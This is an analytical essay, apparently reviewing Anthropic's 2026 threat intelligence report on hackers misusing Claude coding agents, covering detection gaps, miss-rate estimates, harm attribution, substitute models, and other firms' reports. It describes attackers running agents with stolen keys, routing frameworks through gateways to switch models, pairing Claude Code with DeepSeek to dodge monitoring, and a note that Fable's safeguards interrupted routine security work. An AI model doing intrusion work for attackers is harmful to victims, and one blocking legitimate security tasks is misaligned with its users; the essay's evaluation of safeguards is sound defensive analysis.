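| Time from first misuse to detection | How long an attacker can work undisturbed | No detection dates, only how long some of the activity lasted |
| Share of operations missed | How much hacking escapes the safeguards altogether | Nothing |
| Share of harm prevented | How much difference the safeguards make to victims | A description of harm that happened |
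| Rate of return after a ban | How long a ban keeps people out | Nothing |

The durations are a poor guide to when Anthropic detected the operations, because it may have noticed an operation early and kept watching, or found it afterwards in stored records. The November 2025 report did give a detection date for GTG-1002, mid-September 2025.

A detection time also means little unless the reader knows how long the attack took. Anthropic describes break-ins that took two to three hours. Noticing one of these within a day would be fast but still too late to stop it. A more useful figure would be the share of operations that Anthropic stopped before any data left the victim's network.

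Anthropic also doesn't say how much misuse there is. Martin, writing for the security news site The Record, pointed out that the report lacks broader figures on how much Anthropic is detecting. The closest figure is the 832 accounts in Anthropic's June study, but the researchers selected those from accounts the company had already caught. Anthropic's totals for all bans run into the millions and include people banned only for living in an unsupported country. So the six groups could be most of the serious hackers on Claude or a tiny fraction of them.

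Anthropic could publish some of these figures at little risk. It knows when a banned account sent its first harmful request, and attackers would learn almost nothing about what triggers an investigation from a median delay across hundreds of accounts. It could also break down its leads by source, which its *Threat Intelligence* page lists as its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. If outsiders supplied most of the leads in hacking cases, that would suggest Anthropic's own systems were missing a lot.

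The miss rate is harder to estimate, because Anthropic can't count the operations it hasn't found. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by comparing two separate catches, and the same method could work here. If companies that clean up after break-ins confirmed 20 operations in which the attackers used Claude, and Anthropic had already detected 12 of them, its detection rate would be about 60 per cent and its miss rate about 40 per cent.

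This estimate would be reliable only if the other companies found their 20 operations independently of Anthropic, and if those operations were about as easy for Anthropic to detect as any others. Both conditions are doubtful, because AI and security companies exchange tips, and an attacker who hides well from victims may also hide well from Anthropic. A rough estimate with known weaknesses would still be more informative than none.

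### Why six cases can't give a miss rate

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. An operation therefore appears in the report only if Anthropic detected it and thought it worth describing. This leaves out anyone Anthropic never noticed, and it would also leave out someone who gave up after a few refusals, because that wouldn't make an interesting case study.

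Two imaginary services show how much this can hide.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that attackers attempt | 100 | 400 |
| Stopped early by a refusal or block | 60 | 60 |
| Detected later | 30 | 30 |
| Never detected | 10 | 310 |
| Share missed | 10% | 78% |
| Case studies published | 6 | 6 |

If each service reports only the six most striking of its 30 late detections, the two reports could be identical. Every attacker in both reports would get a long way before anyone stopped them, even though Service A stops most attackers early and Service B misses more than three-quarters of them.

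The six cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with Claude, but they don't reliably show how often attackers do it. Anthropic was also more likely to select cases with heavy use of agents, because that is part of what makes a case novel. This weakens its claim that AI executed or orchestrated the attack in a majority of the operations. In the broader June study, about ten times as many accounts used Claude to write malware as to move around inside a network.

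### The case that the safeguards fell short

All six groups had broken into something or stolen something before Anthropic stopped them. The ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-20006 had already got much of what they wanted.

The most worrying example of scale is GTG-50029, a single hacktivist who got into at least 14 organisations. At one media outlet, they planted a script that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers, then searched for the login sessions of the editorial staff. The time and skill needed for such work used to limit how many victims one person could handle, but Claude removed much of that limit and the safeguards didn't restore it.

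For weeks, Claude did work that Anthropic prohibits even for verified security professionals, and the way the cases were selected doesn't excuse that. But the thefts don't show how well the current safeguards perform, because some may have happened before automatic cyber blocks began in April 2026.

It is also unclear how much of the harm to attribute to Claude. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, which criminals were using long before they had AI. Claude helped the affiliates understand unfamiliar systems and take data from them faster. Some of the thefts would probably have happened anyway, more slowly and against fewer victims, but Anthropic has no comparison group to estimate how many.

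Some of the reported harm is uncertain too. In a case involving an energy company, the affiliates claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. A measure of harm should give different weights to a name on a target list, a claimed ability and a confirmed theft.

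Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads. The cyber chapter has no equivalent. Its ARiES score measures how dangerous an actor's use of AI is, not how much damage was done. Even a simple scale that separated attempts, break-ins, thefts and confirmed losses would let readers compare one report with the next.

### The case that they worked

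Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its best-protected models. Whether that means none occurred depends on how good Anthropic is at finding it. If *k* operations take place and Anthropic has a probability *d* of detecting each one, independently of the others, the chance that it finds none is

(1 − d)ᵏ

| Operations that took place | Chance of finding none if Anthropic detects 10% | If it detects 50% | If it detects 90% |
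|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

So if Anthropic's detection is even moderately good, hackers were probably not using Fable in large numbers, but Anthropic could easily have missed one or two. The formula may also overstate the chance of detection, because it assumes that detections are independent. If several groups shared a jailbreak that left no obvious trace, Anthropic might miss them all.

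Anthropic probably searched for misuse of these models more thoroughly than for misuse of Opus, because it required data retention for them. But the public could use Fable for only about nine weeks of the period the report covers. Anthropic might not have found an operation that began in August before it published the report on 10 September.

The phrase "no malicious activity" is also ambiguous. Some hackers surely tried a request on Fable and were blocked. Anthropic presumably means that it found no operation in which Fable gave real help, but it doesn't say so or publish the number of blocked attempts. The finding also doesn't show why hackers stayed away from Fable. They may have expected to be blocked or been satisfied with cheaper models.

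GTG-50020 searched for an unreleased Claude model and failed to get access. Anthropic can be more confident of that than that nobody misused Fable, because it should be able to list everyone with access to an unreleased model. But this was a success for access controls, which decide who can reach a model. The misuse safeguards on the models already on sale didn't stop the same group from attacking about thirty AI companies.

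Anthropic also ended the operations, at least on its own service, and helped victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. The bans were useful even after a theft because losing Claude would have slowed the affiliates' next attacks. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many potential victims its bans protected.

The cyber chapter gives no example of a hacking group that Anthropic stopped before its first break-in, although the influence chapter describes several operations that Anthropic disrupted before they could build an audience. Anthropic may have stopped many hacking groups this early and thought them too dull to describe, but a few short examples would have supported its case better than another account of a large theft.

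### What attackers could do without Claude

Even perfect safeguards on Claude would leave attackers with other tools. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which supply much of the scaffolding for an automated intrusion and which Anthropic can't withdraw. GTG-50020 ran its framework through a gateway, a program that passes an agent's requests to a model. An attacker with this kind of setup can switch models without rebuilding the rest.

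Attackers kept using such frameworks after the September cases. Google's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, describes recent intrusions in which attackers automated much of the work with ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks.

A framework still needs a capable model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an obvious choice for an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On this estimate, an attacker in October could download a model roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models had been in March or April, the same spring that GTG-50029 ran its campaign.

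The estimate suggests that safeguards on a new model give defenders about half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers can get a similarly skilled model without safeguards. In practice defenders may have somewhat longer, because attackers need expensive hardware to run a large model and time to set it up.

Some attackers already combine products from different companies. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes logs that researchers recovered from a 2026 campaign. Claude Code ran commands, managed long sessions and set up phishing pages, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the methods, wrote scripts and looked for alternatives when an attack failed. The researchers called DeepSeek's model the "underlying reasoning model". The attackers may therefore have used Claude Code without using a Claude model, in which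 case Anthropic might have seen few or none of their requests.

A simple calculation shows why replacements matter so much. Imagine that Anthropic blocks every attacker completely. If a share *s* of the harm comes from people who then switch to another tool, and that tool lets them do a fraction *r* of the damage they would have done with Claude, the share of harm prevented is

1 − s × r

If 70 per cent of the harm comes from people who switch to a replacement that is 80 per cent as useful, perfect safeguards prevent 44 per cent of the harm. If everyone switches to something equally useful, the safeguards prevent none of it. Nobody knows the real values, which probably differ between a state service with its own engineers and a lone beginner.

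The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, Anthropic's data would understate what the most capable attackers do. The firm also found in its own tests that Fable's safeguards interrupted routine security work. Strict blocks may therefore inconvenience defenders while the best attackers go elsewhere.

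General crime statistics don't show how much AI adds. Mishcon de Reya cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. AI may have contributed to the rise, but slower repairs or a few badly flawed products could also have caused it.

The groups in the September report went to considerable trouble to use Claude, which is one good reason not to dismiss the safeguards. They searched millions of apps and containers for keys, and GTG-50021 found customers by promising cheap Claude access. They would have had less reason to do this if other models had been just as good. Stolen keys also provide free computing power and cover, so the demand for them doesn't prove that Claude was much better, but it suggests that attackers lose something when they can't use it.

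### What other companies disclose

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish reports on the misuse of AI, but they see different parts of an attack.

| Company | Main evidence | What its 2026 reports add on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests to Claude and its replies | Long case studies of six groups, with indicators of compromise |
| OpenAI | Requests to ChatGPT and its replies, and public posts | Very little, since the case studies mainly concern scams and influence operations |
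| Google | Requests to Gemini, investigations at victims and its own research | Intrusions and malware involving several companies' AI tools |
| Microsoft | Malware and affected networks | A detailed account of the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, without naming the AI model |

OpenAI's reports are the closest in form to Anthropic's. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China and spread messages about data centres and American tariffs. OpenAI put the impact of the second group in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation.

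None of these three reports includes a network intrusion among its case studies, but Microsoft thanked OpenAI for helping with the hotel Wi-Fi investigation, so OpenAI evidently did deal with hackers in 2026. A lack of hacking cases in a company's reports is therefore weak evidence that hackers avoid its models.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) is a case study of Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked them to criminal groups because they posted evidence of their work on Telegram. In the same month, OpenAI (2025) said that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total covers every kind of misuse but counts only the networks OpenAI caught, so it doesn't show what share it missed either.

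Martin praised Anthropic for publishing more detailed analysis than OpenAI, along with indicators that security teams can use. The comparison is fair on detail but less fair on indicators, because the OpenAI report Martin had in mind was mostly about scams and propaganda, and a list of network addresses is most useful against break-ins.

Google has the broadest view. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 11 May draws on activity in Gemini, its own AI model, and on the work of Mandiant, its division that investigates break-ins for clients. Mandiant can find attacks by people who never used Gemini. The November edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), expressly covers other companies' tools. Anthropic has no comparable view inside victims' networks and depends on partners for that information.

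In May, Google also reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google said its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented that from happening". The cyber chapter lacks an example like this, in which a company may have stopped an attack early and describes the result with suitable caution.

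Google also published a report in September, the day before Anthropic's. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes a conclusion very close to Anthropic's. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that in one of Google's cases, attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a mass credential theft, all in under six hours. SecurityBrief describes another intruder who entered a victim's cloud account with an exposed GitHub token, switched on AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run them. Google said it disabled accounts and other assets in several of these campaigns.

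Two companies with different evidence reached similar conclusions in the same week, which makes the general trend more believable. But both sell AI and security products, so they have a commercial interest in those conclusions.

Reports from later in the year support this. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By 16 November, Google reported that attackers were increasingly moving to autonomous multi-agent systems. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) presented this as the start of an era of autonomous attacks. These findings don't show how often Claude's safeguards fail, partly because investigators examining a victim's network often can't tell which model the attacker used.

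### How experts reacted

Security experts largely praised the September report, according to Martin. David Agranovich compared AI with the commercial spyware industry, which also gave people abilities they could never have developed themselves.

Andreas Maier's newsletter article *AI in the Crosshairs* (2026) was more critical. Maier praised the detail in the case studies and the published indicators, but objected that the report also serves to defend Anthropic's products. He argued that Anthropic promotes its newer, better-guarded models, Fable and Mythos, by stressing that the hackers didn't use them. He also pointed out that outsiders can't check the findings properly without the original logs or conversations.

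The complaint about promotion is partly fair, because the absence of cases on Fable can prove little. But Anthropic also disclosed much that reflects badly on Claude, including its part in stealing data from people who had never used Claude. Publishing the full logs would be a bad remedy because they contain stolen passwords and private records. An independent auditor could instead examine them confidentially and report whether they support Anthropic's account.

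Maier also credits the case studies with timelines, which is a little generous when they contain no detection dates.

Critics of the November 2025 report complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, so defenders couldn't search their networks for the same attackers or test Anthropic's claims. The report had sections on each phase of the attack and on Anthropic's response, but none on indicators. Anthropic included them in the September 2026 report, which answers that criticism.

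Some researchers also doubted in 2025 that agents could carry out multi-step attacks without human help, or that they were much better than older automated tools. That doubt is harder to defend now. Google, drawing partly on evidence from victims, has since described highly automated intrusions, and the 2026 safety tests found that Claude models could write working exploits.

Another objection from 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's remark that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", holds up better. Anthropic now says much the same about the September cases, in which most of the methods were familiar. But the lack of novelty is less reassuring than it first seemed, because familiar methods can do more damage when one person can use them against dozens of organisations at once.

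### Problems specific to coding agents

Some of the safeguards' weaknesses in the September cases come from how coding agents work. The most basic problem is that an intrusion consists largely of ordinary technical steps. A payment company can look for one plainly suspicious event, such as a large transfer to a new account, but an agent working for an attacker may never do anything as plainly suspicious.

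Agents also work unattended for long periods. In the ShinyHunters activity, agents helped take more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. At that rate, if Anthropic had reviewed the account once a day, the attackers could have taken nearly 1,500 sets between two reviews. No team of investigators, however large, can read everything that thousands of agents do in real time, so automatic systems have to pause suspicious work first and let a person decide afterwards. This will interrupt some honest programmers.

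The agent's program runs on the user's machine, where Anthropic has little control. A web host can shut down a criminal's server and an email provider can lock a criminal out of a mailbox, but Anthropic can only stop Claude from responding. The attacker may then be able to connect the same program to another model, as the people in the DeepSeek case apparently did.

### Problems that any online service has

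Stolen credentials and false identities were problems long before AI services existed. Criminals steal logins for banks, shops and cloud services for the same reasons they steal AI keys, and those businesses also struggle to tell a thief from a customer. False accounts are just as common. CyberScoop reports that Alibaba's collection of Claude's answers involved more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak.

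Online services already have reasonably good defences against these problems, such as short-lived credentials and spending limits, and Anthropic offers versions of them. A better classifier would not have protected a key that a developer had left in a public app, so a group's success with such a key is little evidence of whether Anthropic can recognise an attack by a coding agent.

The two kinds of problem make each other worse, though. A thief with a stolen AI key can run a team of agents for weeks and attack people who have no connection with the key's owner. Wider use of short-lived tokens would reduce this risk even if Anthropic got no better at judging an attacker's intentions.
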